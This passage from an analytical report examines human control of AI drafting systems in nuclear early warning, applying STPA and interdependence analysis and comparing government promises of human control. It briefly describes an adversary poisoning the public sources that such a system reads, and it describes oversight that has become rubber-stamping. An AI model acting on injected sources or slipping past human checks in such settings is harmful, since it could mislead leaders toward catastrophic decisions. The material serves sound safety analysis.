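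The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The result is encouraging but not a controlled test, because the 26 qualifying teams also differed in walking software, interfaces and skill. A failed grasp is also easy to see, whereas a false attack assessment may look exactly like a true one.

One advantage for nuclear command is that the method assumes no fixed order of work. The table can describe a commander who reads the draft, doubts it and calls a radar site again just as well as one who collects all the data first. The main drawback is the coordination required. The contest penalized teams for communicating with their robot, and the winners accepted the penalty so they could work with it closely. A head of state with six minutes to decide does not have time to coordinate that closely on every row of the table. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be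 as harmful as too little, but designers have to judge for themselves how much is enough.

The method can also overstate redundancy, because an officer who had read the draft would still count as a helper in the table, even though that officer would probably repeat the draft's errors. To prevent this, an analyst would have to add a column for the source of each helper's information.

### STPA: losses, hazards and the control structure

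System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with this problem more directly. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it to find hazards before an accident, and its main premise is that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a pilot who aimed at another Navy aircraft during a planned test and tried to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. The software did what its designers intended, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the feature.

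According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers first applied the theory behind STPA to the missile and early warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s.

An analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for a system will not accept. For the imaginary state, two are enough:

- L1: a nuclear war that starts by mistake
- L2: the failure to answer a real attack

The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it:

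- H1: leaders believe that an attack is under way when it is not (leads to L1)
- H2: leaders have no usable warning of a real attack in time to respond (leads to L2)

An enemy launch is not a hazard in this sense, because the state's own designers cannot control it. For a nuclear power plant, Leveson and Thomas similarly treat a release of radioactive material as the hazard and the direction of the wind as part of the environment. The links between hazards and losses already show that H1 is so dangerous because the state is prepared to launch on warning. Its leaders could therefore reduce the danger by changing that policy, without modifying the software.

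The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. Public descriptions of nuclear command fit this format. A very simple structure for the imaginary state has three levels.

| Who gives commands | Commands | Who or what receives them | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Standing orders in peacetime; orders to launch or hold in a crisis | Launch crews | Attack assessments, advice, reports from the forces |
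| Warning commander | Release, correct or withdraw an assessment | Drafting system and communications staff | Drafts, sensor displays, telephone reports, acknowledgments |
| Launch crews | Launch | Missiles | Missile status |

A command in the diagram is only something that a person or machine can send. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to assume that anyone will obey it, so the diagram can represent a launch crew that refuses.

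The attack assessment appears in the head of state's row as feedback, because the warning commander has no authority over the head of state. The decision to release the assessment is a command, because it directs the staff and software that send it. Beginners often confuse commands with feedback, but Leveson and Thomas say the mistake rarely matters, since later steps reveal the same problems either way.

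### One command, four kinds of error

Analysts then ask how each command could lead to a hazard. It may be missing, wrong in the circumstances, badly timed or out of order, or in force for too long or too short a time. The table applies these categories to the command "release an attack assessment with a stated level of confidence".

| Kind of error | Unsafe action by the warning commander | Hazard |
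|---|---|---|
| Not given | Releases no assessment during a real attack | H2 |
| Wrongly given | States high confidence when all the evidence comes from one faulty sensor | H1 |
| Wrongly given | States low confidence when a satellite and a radar both detect a real attack | H2 |
| Badly timed or ordered | Releases the assessment before the sensor sites have answered the telephone check | H1 |
| Badly timed or ordered | Releases it too late for leaders to consult anyone | H2 |
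| Wrong duration | Leaves it in force after other sensors have shown that the alarm is false | H1 |

Every entry needs to state its circumstances, because releasing an assessment is safe at some times and dangerous at others. Duration applies only to commands that continue over time. An assessment counts as one if everyone treats it as valid until the commander withdraws it. If release and withdrawal are separate commands, an assessment left in force too long appears as a late withdrawal.

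The analyst turns each error into a design rule. For example, the commander must not release a high-confidence assessment until the sensor sites have answered. Such rules conflict when an attack is real and the telephone lines are dead. The table shows this conflict before a crisis, and somebody then has to decide how long the commander should wait.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of error provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a given command can go wrong. The analyst may still have missed some commands.

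### Why a careful commander might overstate confidence

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen, in what Leveson and Thomas call loss scenarios. The analyst examines the commander's procedures and beliefs, and the information behind those beliefs. For example, the analyst might need to explain why a commander would state high confidence when all the evidence comes from one faulty radar.

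A likely cause is double counting. The radar's message enters the archive, an intelligence summary quotes it, and an ally's report repeats the summary. The drafting system finds three documents and writes that "multiple sources" indicate an attack. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the commander starts with a 1% estimate of an attack, or odds of 1 to 99, and a report like this is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times. One report raises the odds to

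(1/99) × 10 = 10/99, or a probability of about 9%

but three supposedly independent reports raise them to

(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99, or a probability of about 91%

The commander would have reasoned correctly from a false belief about how many sources there were. Requiring every draft to trace each report to the sensor that produced it would remedy this.

The system could also treat its own earlier assessments as evidence. If the archive stores each assessment that the centre sends out, a later search may retrieve an earlier draft, and a "possible" attack reported at 2:00 could then be used to support a "probable" one at 2:05. This is a feedback loop inside one piece of software, and designers could break it by keeping the system's drafts out of its searches.

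Some causes lie in missing or misunderstood information. A radar crew may report a fault by telephone, but the officer who takes the call may have nowhere to enter it, so the next draft repeats the error. In the software, "high confidence" may mean, for example, that the draft closely matches the retrieved reports, while an adviser may take it to mean that an attack is likely. The mistaken radar report of October 1979 reached the White House with the words "high confidence".

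To cover security, Leveson and Thomas add only the question of how an adversary could inject, alter or block the information at each point. For example, a hostile group could try to plant false stories in the public sources the system reads. The commander would then see agreement between the radar and the news without knowing that someone had arranged it.

A correct command can also fail to reach the people who must act on it. Suppose a false assessment starts the ten-minute wait after which the standing order described earlier requires the crews to fire. The commander discovers the error after four minutes and withdraws the assessment, but the software sends the withdrawal only to the advisers, so the crews continue the countdown. The weakness is in the distribution list, not in the drafting system or the commander.

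The profile stays at 7-5-3-2 in all these scenarios. An analyst who used the four-stage model carefully might still find some of them, because reliability is one of its secondary criteria and double counting makes a system unreliable. But the model has no step for tracing a person's command back to the source of that person's beliefs, so finding these scenarios would depend on the analyst's imagination.

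### Public uses of STPA

A search found no public STPA of nuclear command. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a government would have good reason to keep one secret, and analysts may have done similar work under another name. The fields have had at least some contact. In *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, Hayes thanks Leveson and specialists such as Paul Bracken for comments on earlier drafts.

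Engineers have used STPA much more in civil nuclear work. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021), a study with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes STPA as a way to address common causes that defeat diversity. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment so that one fault cannot disable them all. Double counting in the warning centre is this type of problem because having both a satellite and a radar gives little protection if the software mistakes two copies of a radar report for one report from each.

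The closest civil parallel to the drafting system may be the US Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's (2024) work on designing ways to automate information handling in nuclear plants. Its researchers used the accident theory behind STPA to model the flow of information as a control system in its own right. Their approach suggests that an analyst could apply STPA to software that writes reports but operates no machinery.

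### What STPA costs

STPA takes skilled work, whereas an official can write a four-number profile in an afternoon. Thomas (2024) tells newcomers in a tutorial that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly because new practitioners "may get stuck" and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA requires far fewer resources than older methods of hazard analysis and has found more problems in every comparison. These are the judgments of people who developed and teach the method, and they are comparing it with laborious techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of failures.

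The results also depend on what the diagram includes. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars blocked a ferry system in Washington state. The cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the ferry's motion triggered it. They use the story to show that nothing had failed, but it also shows the limits of drawing a system in advance, because few people would have included a car's anti-theft device in a diagram of a ferry system. The 1979 training tape incident, which began in software testing, poses the same difficulty.

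STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this choice by arguing that software and people do not fail at random as metal parts do, so a failure rate for them means little. Their position is reasonable, but it leaves an official with a long list of scenarios and no estimate of which is most likely. The analyst can rank them only by the severity of the losses, and in nuclear command nearly all the losses are catastrophic. STPA alone also cannot show whether the chance of an accidental launch is below a set threshold. To analyze digital equipment in power plants, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories combined STPA with fault trees, after research for the electricity industry concluded that no single method was adequate (Clark 2019).

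Secrecy makes these frameworks harder to apply. Someone outside government can draw a control structure only from public doctrine, and will miss the connections that matter most, such as who receives a withdrawn assessment. People with access can draw a better diagram, but fewer reviewers can check it.

The enemy is the hardest part to include. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around what its designers can at least partly control, which leaves the other government outside. An analyst can treat that government as a source of worst-case conditions, but its alert level is partly a reaction to the state's own, as in the two-equation model, so it is not independent of the system. The analyst could instead model the other government as a second set of commanders and guess at their beliefs. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), a report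 on an international workshop, gives reason to distrust such guesses, finding that the way nuclear-armed states would interact in a conflict is "poorly understood".

### The four frameworks compared

The table compares what an analyst can record with each framework.

| Framework | Who is represented | Feedback | Authority given in advance | A system that mixes analysis and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
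| Four-stage model | One operator, or one post at a time | Not between posts | Only in notes beside the profile | Needs a separate level for each stage, which is hard to assign |
| Defense Science Board | Roles at several levels of command | Changes in roles as events unfold | Part of the planning phase | Appears under each responsibility it affects |
| Interdependence analysis | Every performer and helper | What each must see and be able to influence | Possible as a task, but without a special place | Appears in a row for each task |
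| STPA | Everyone in the control structure | The basis of the method | A command that may stay in force too long | Counts as feedback or as a command, whatever its stage |

STPA handles advance authority best because it includes errors in how long a command stays in force. The American instructions that President Johnson corrected in 1968, which had stayed in force too long, are a clear example. The Defense Science Board's framework includes delegation in its timeline but has no procedure for finding such an error.

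Mixed functions are also easier to handle without stages. An analyst applying the four-stage model to the false report about the Chinese ship would have to decide whether such forceful analysis counted as help with the decision. An analyst using STPA could skip that question. The report was feedback to the people who could order a boarding, and it gave them a false belief about the cargo. The analyst would then ask how they could have learned where the report came from.

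Interdependence analysis is probably the most useful of the three for designing the drafting system, because its requirements translate directly into features, such as a list of omitted reports or a button to exclude a faulty radar. It is less useful for the launch decision as a whole. Distributed cognition partly overlaps with it in describing how a team reasons, but gives a designer fewer instructions.

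None of the three frameworks fully replaces the four-stage model. The older model tries to predict how well an operator will perform after a machine fails, which the three frameworks do not, and they offer no vocabulary as quick to use as its levels. Dickerson and colleagues cite NRC researchers who consider a simple division between human and machine inadequate for advanced automation. Yet the agency's October 2024 draft rule would still have required designers of new reactors to document who or what performs each safety function.

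The older model is enough when one person uses a tool, sees its errors quickly and can correct them before anyone else relies on them. A display that highlights objects for a single radar operator may meet these conditions during routine tracking. The drafting system meets them only while the draft is on the commander's screen. The staff could use the ten-point scale to agree that the system may offer one interpretation and no recommendation. They would need a control structure to identify who acts on the assessment after the commander signs it.

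## What promises of human control cover, and a standard not based on stages

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the work that leads up to it. In the imaginary state, the warning centre's system drafts the attack assessment and the commander signs it, but no machine issues an order. Whether this breaks such a promise depends on the promise's wording.

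### Informing, deciding and executing

DoD's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a Biden administration policy statement, has the broadest American wording. It promises a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the promise to the sensors, the analysts and the planners who narrow the president's options, and "executing" extends it to the launch crews.

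France, Britain and the United States used similar wording in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. The promise does not mention AI, so it applies equally to older kinds of automation.

The US State Department put nearly the same words into the original draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Shanahan points out that the published version leaves those words out and never mentions nuclear weapons. Governments that endorsed it therefore promised nothing specific about nuclear command.

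On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording does not cover the warning data, the assessment or the list of options.

Congress addressed human control of nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how weapon systems function or alter the way forces validate messages from their commanders. The president's decisions on nuclear use must still require "positive human actions". The section's heading calls it a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable rule. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*,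 published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, explains that the section permits AI in early warning as long as humans give the final authorization.

The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025. In Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and confirm that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

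According to the UN General Assembly's record, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. China, France, Britain and the United States had already promised human control in some form, so the nuclear-weapon states' votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to the Assembly setting rules for their command systems.

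In the preamble, the Assembly credited the "informing and executing" wording to France and Britain alone, although the United States had used it in 2022. The Assembly may have left out the United States only because the two European governments had repeated the wording more recently. It may also have doubted whether the Trump administration stands by a promise made under Biden.

The latest understanding dates from November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 understanding did, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge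 of military AI* (2026), notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

### The drafting system under each promise

The table matches these promises with the four stages. The last column applies each one to the drafting system.

| Commitment | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation | Does it require human control of the drafting system? |
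|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical | Yes, if drafting is critical |
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | If critical | If critical | Yes | If critical | Yes, if drafting is critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not stated | No |
| US defence act, section 1638 | Only to protect safeguards | Only to protect safeguards | Yes | Yes | No, unless it weakens a safeguard |
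| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Only if releasing an assessment is a "military decision" |

An attack assessment is critical to informing a decision to retaliate, so the 2022 wording covers the drafting system. It's harder to say whether the wording covers an image-recognition program in a distant army office whose output goes into the commander's background reading. That depends on what counts as "critical," which the government that made the promise decides.

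None of the promises sets a level of automation. Software that releases the assessment unless the commander objects within 30 seconds would be at level 6 on the ten-point scale, and an official could still say that a human was involved. The imaginary state could therefore keep every promise in the table without anyone checking a draft properly.

Narrow promises still have advantages. Shanahan considers automating launch authority one of the gravest risks, but relatively easy to prohibit because people understand it well. Two rivals are more likely to mean the same thing by "the decision to use nuclear weapons" than by "all actions critical to informing" it. A narrow promise that both understand may restrain them more than a broad one that each interprets as it likes.

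### Tracking and tracing

A government could instead ask whether people really control the outcome, whichever stages the machine performs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons used the phrase "meaningful human control" for this idea. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza from one person to a whole system of people, machines and institutions. In the original theory, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of making decisions responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would have braked for a child is in control of the car even if no child appears. In the extended theory, the system must meet two conditions.

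- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

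Having a person at the controls isn't enough to satisfy these conditions, and may not be necessary at every moment. Nobody is operating a lift door when it touches a passenger and reopens, but the door responds to the reason its designers fitted a sensor, and an engineer can answer for it. A bored guard who presses "approve" every time a light comes on may satisfy neither condition.

Both conditions apply to the system as a whole, so an analyst can apply them to a language model's paragraph without settling whether it is analysis or a recommendation. The analyst needs to ask whether the paragraph helps the right reasons to affect the outcome, and whether someone who understands it can answer for it.

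### A head of state with six minutes

Suppose the head of state receives the drafting system's assessment as a one-page summary, with six minutes left to decide. It gives high confidence that 40 missiles are on their way from a rival. The head of state would want to retaliate only if the attack was real, deliberate and aimed at their country. To test tracking, an analyst can change one of these facts at a time and ask whether the decision would change too.

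| Change in the facts | What should happen | How the system could fail to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The only radar reporting the missiles is faulty | The stated confidence falls | The radar crew reports the fault by telephone, but nobody enters it |
| The missiles are heading for a third country | The head of state sees that the country is not under attack | The summary gives the number of missiles but not their targets |
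| The rival's leader calls to say the launch was an accident | The head of state considers waiting | The aide who takes the call cannot reach the conference in time |

In each case the head of state could reason correctly from the summary and still make the wrong decision. Tracking can also fail when the summary is right. If the summary mentions the faulty radar but the head of state has time only to say yes or no, the warning may have no effect. In that situation, a later deadline could improve human control more than better software would.

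Tracing has a different weakness. The head of state knows who will have to answer for a nuclear war, but may not know that the drafting system can count one radar report three times. The software's developers may know about the double counting, but not that a standing order depends on the confidence figure. The commander, who works with the system and signs its drafts, is a better candidate. But without training in how drafts go wrong, or the authority to hold one back, the commander is only signing for something nobody at the centre understands.

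The state could fix some of this in peacetime by training the commander on false drafts, telling the developers what their output might set off, and having the head of state rehearse with misleading summaries. Pre-delegation is harder to fix because the leader who best understood a standing order may be dead when it takes effect.

### Whether faster warning buys time

The closest application to nuclear early warning is by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They don't use tracking and tracing. In their view, people have to catch the system's failures, answer for the results and exercise moral judgment. They consider catching failures especially important when a machine only gives advice. To do it, people must be able to

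- judge whether the machine's inferences are true
- form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations
- foresee the likely effects of acting on them
- filter what the machine tells them.

They adapted this list from a 2021 position paper on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A commander who signed drafts without reading them would not meet this standard, even with full authority to reject them.

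Amoroso and colleagues use the standard to question the main argument for AI in early warning, that faster analysis gives leaders more time. They give three reasons people would need extra time to check the output. A system's average accuracy does not show whether it is right about a particular alarm. Machine-learning systems make some mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, as researchers have shown with specially altered inputs. And people often can't see why the system produced a given result, which makes it slower to check.

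A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the first reason. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It will produce a false alarm about once every ten years. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system always detects it, there will be about 100 false alarms for every true one. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

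1 / (100 + 1), or about 1%

even though the system classifies 99.99% of harmless events correctly. The chance would be higher during a severe crisis, when an attack is more likely, but officials would still have good reason to check.

The checking may cancel the gain in speed. If the software cuts the assessment from eight minutes to two, then

time gained = 6 minutes − extra checking time

The head of state gains two minutes if the new system needs four more minutes of checking than the old one, and loses two if it needs eight more.

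The argument depends on how much extra checking the new system needs. Warning officers already telephone the sensor sites to check older systems, so only checks beyond those count against the new one. They could also make some of the calls while the software was still writing. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long any of this takes. Their argument is a strong reason to measure it before a government claims that AI saves time, but it does not show that AI can't save time.

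They also describe a case in which superiors created the time pressure. Journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used AI to list potential bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources told the journalists that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated, and that one reviewer normally spent about 20 seconds on each. If the reports are accurate, a person approved every target, which would satisfy a promise of human involvement but not the standard Amoroso and colleagues propose.

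The comparison with nuclear warning is loose, because missile alarms are rare and the missiles' flight time mainly sets the deadline. But one of the pressures would probably carry over. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a false alarm can blame the machine. A commander might sign a doubtful draft for that reason alone, so a government that wants officers to check drafts has to protect those who reject them in good faith.

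Amoroso and colleagues propose displays that suit human limits, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism. They suggest that designers deliberately slow people down at the most serious decisions, which is difficult when the whole decision takes six minutes. Slowing down is easier for a state that can wait until after the first missiles land. According to the 2022 posture review, American forces can launch during an attack, but the United States does not rely on doing so.

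### Measurement, blame and verification

Meaningful human control is hard to measure. Researchers could test tracking with pairs of exercises that differ in one important fact. If that difference should change the officers' decision in all 20 pairs but did so in only 12, the score would be 60%. But nobody has established what score would be high enough for nuclear weapons, and an exercise can't show how people would act if they believed they had minutes to live.

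The researchers would also have to decide which reasons are relevant. A system could respond perfectly to the wishes of a reckless leader. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that they meant moral reasons, which exclude recklessness. Officials would then have to agree on many ethical questions before they could say whether a system was under control.

Responsibility may also be spread so widely that nobody can be held responsible. Suppose one official understands the sensors, another the software, a third the standing orders and a fourth the launch procedures. After a mistaken launch, each could truthfully say that they had not known how the parts would combine to cause it. A government could make one person responsible for understanding the whole path, and an STPA control structure would show what that person had to learn. The appointment would achieve little unless that person also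 had the power to take the software out of service. International law might not settle who was responsible afterwards because, as Amoroso and colleagues note, lawyers still debate whether a state may be excused for using force when it honestly but mistakenly believes it is under attack.

The most serious practical difficulty is that states can't easily verify one another's promises. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a commander reads a draft before signing it. Inspectors would need access to software, procedures and exercises, and what they learned could help an enemy disable the system. The state could also change the software the day after the inspectors left. Even for Perimeter, former Soviet officers still give conflicting accounts of whether the system needed a crew.

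Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is considering less human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilizing. A promise of human control may do little to reassure outsiders who cannot check it.

Verification may still matter less here than it does for limits on weapons. A state that secretly builds extra missiles may gain an advantage over its rival, but one that secretly removes its human checks also becomes more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Most governments therefore have a selfish reason to keep this promise even without verification. The reason is weaker for a government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike, or that wants to frighten an enemy with an automatic response.

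In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a broader dialogue, to meet by November. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of the false report, Washington could have used such a channel to explain the error, but Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

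### Disclosure and fail-safe reviews

Governments can examine their own systems even when they can't inspect anyone else's. They could start with Shanahan's proposal that staff disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options, which would be fairly easy to adopt. Once most reports involve some AI, a label reading only "AI used" would give the reader almost no information. A useful disclosure would include the name of the tool, whether it was used to search, summarize, interpret or format, the original sources, and the name of the person who checked them.

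The disclosure would also have to stay with the information when somebody copied it into another report. The rule would have to apply outside nuclear command too, because the false report about the Chinese ship came from there.

A head of state with six minutes could not read a page of such notes, but the warning commander could use them beforehand to count the separate sensors supporting the assessment and put that number at the top of the summary. Disclosure would also help with tracing, because investigators would know who had used which system. It would help less with tracking, because it can't make a leader respond to a doubt.

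Shanahan also wants detailed studies of how AI in conventional forces and intelligence could influence nuclear decisions, with the possible effects ranked from most likely to most dangerous. Staff would need to inventory systems belonging to many organizations, and Shanahan thinks they would need help from technology companies and universities. The studies would need regular updates as AI advances. Some studies might show that a particular use is too dangerous to permit.

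A fail-safe review is instead meant to find ways a state's own nuclear weapons system could cause a disaster. In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack warning systems. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, welcomed the plan as a way to strengthen safeguards against false warnings, blunders and unintentional use. He wanted the review to be independent and thorough, to produce meaningful recommendations for the president, and to encourage other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own.

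Independent review would be hard to arrange, because the people who know the systems best usually work for the organizations that run them or the companies that supply them. Reviewers would need full security clearances, access to the software and its suppliers, and permission to run unannounced exercises with false data. They would also need some assurance that officials would act on their findings. Identifying a danger does not guarantee the money to remove it. NORAD requested a separate test computer before the 1979 false alarm but did not get the funding.

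Without revealing its weaknesses or the classified results, a state could tell other governments that a review had taken place, who had led it and what kinds of failure it had covered. It could also describe its methods to a rival that wanted to conduct a similar review. These disclosures would fall well short of verification, but they would give outsiders more to judge than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

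The scope of a review would need as much care as its independence. The posture review lists nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems, which would cover the imaginary state's drafting system. The list would not obviously cover a chatbot in a conventional headquarters, even if that chatbot had helped write a report the drafting system uses. Because a supplier can replace the underlying language model in an afternoon, a review would also have to specify which software changes require a new review.
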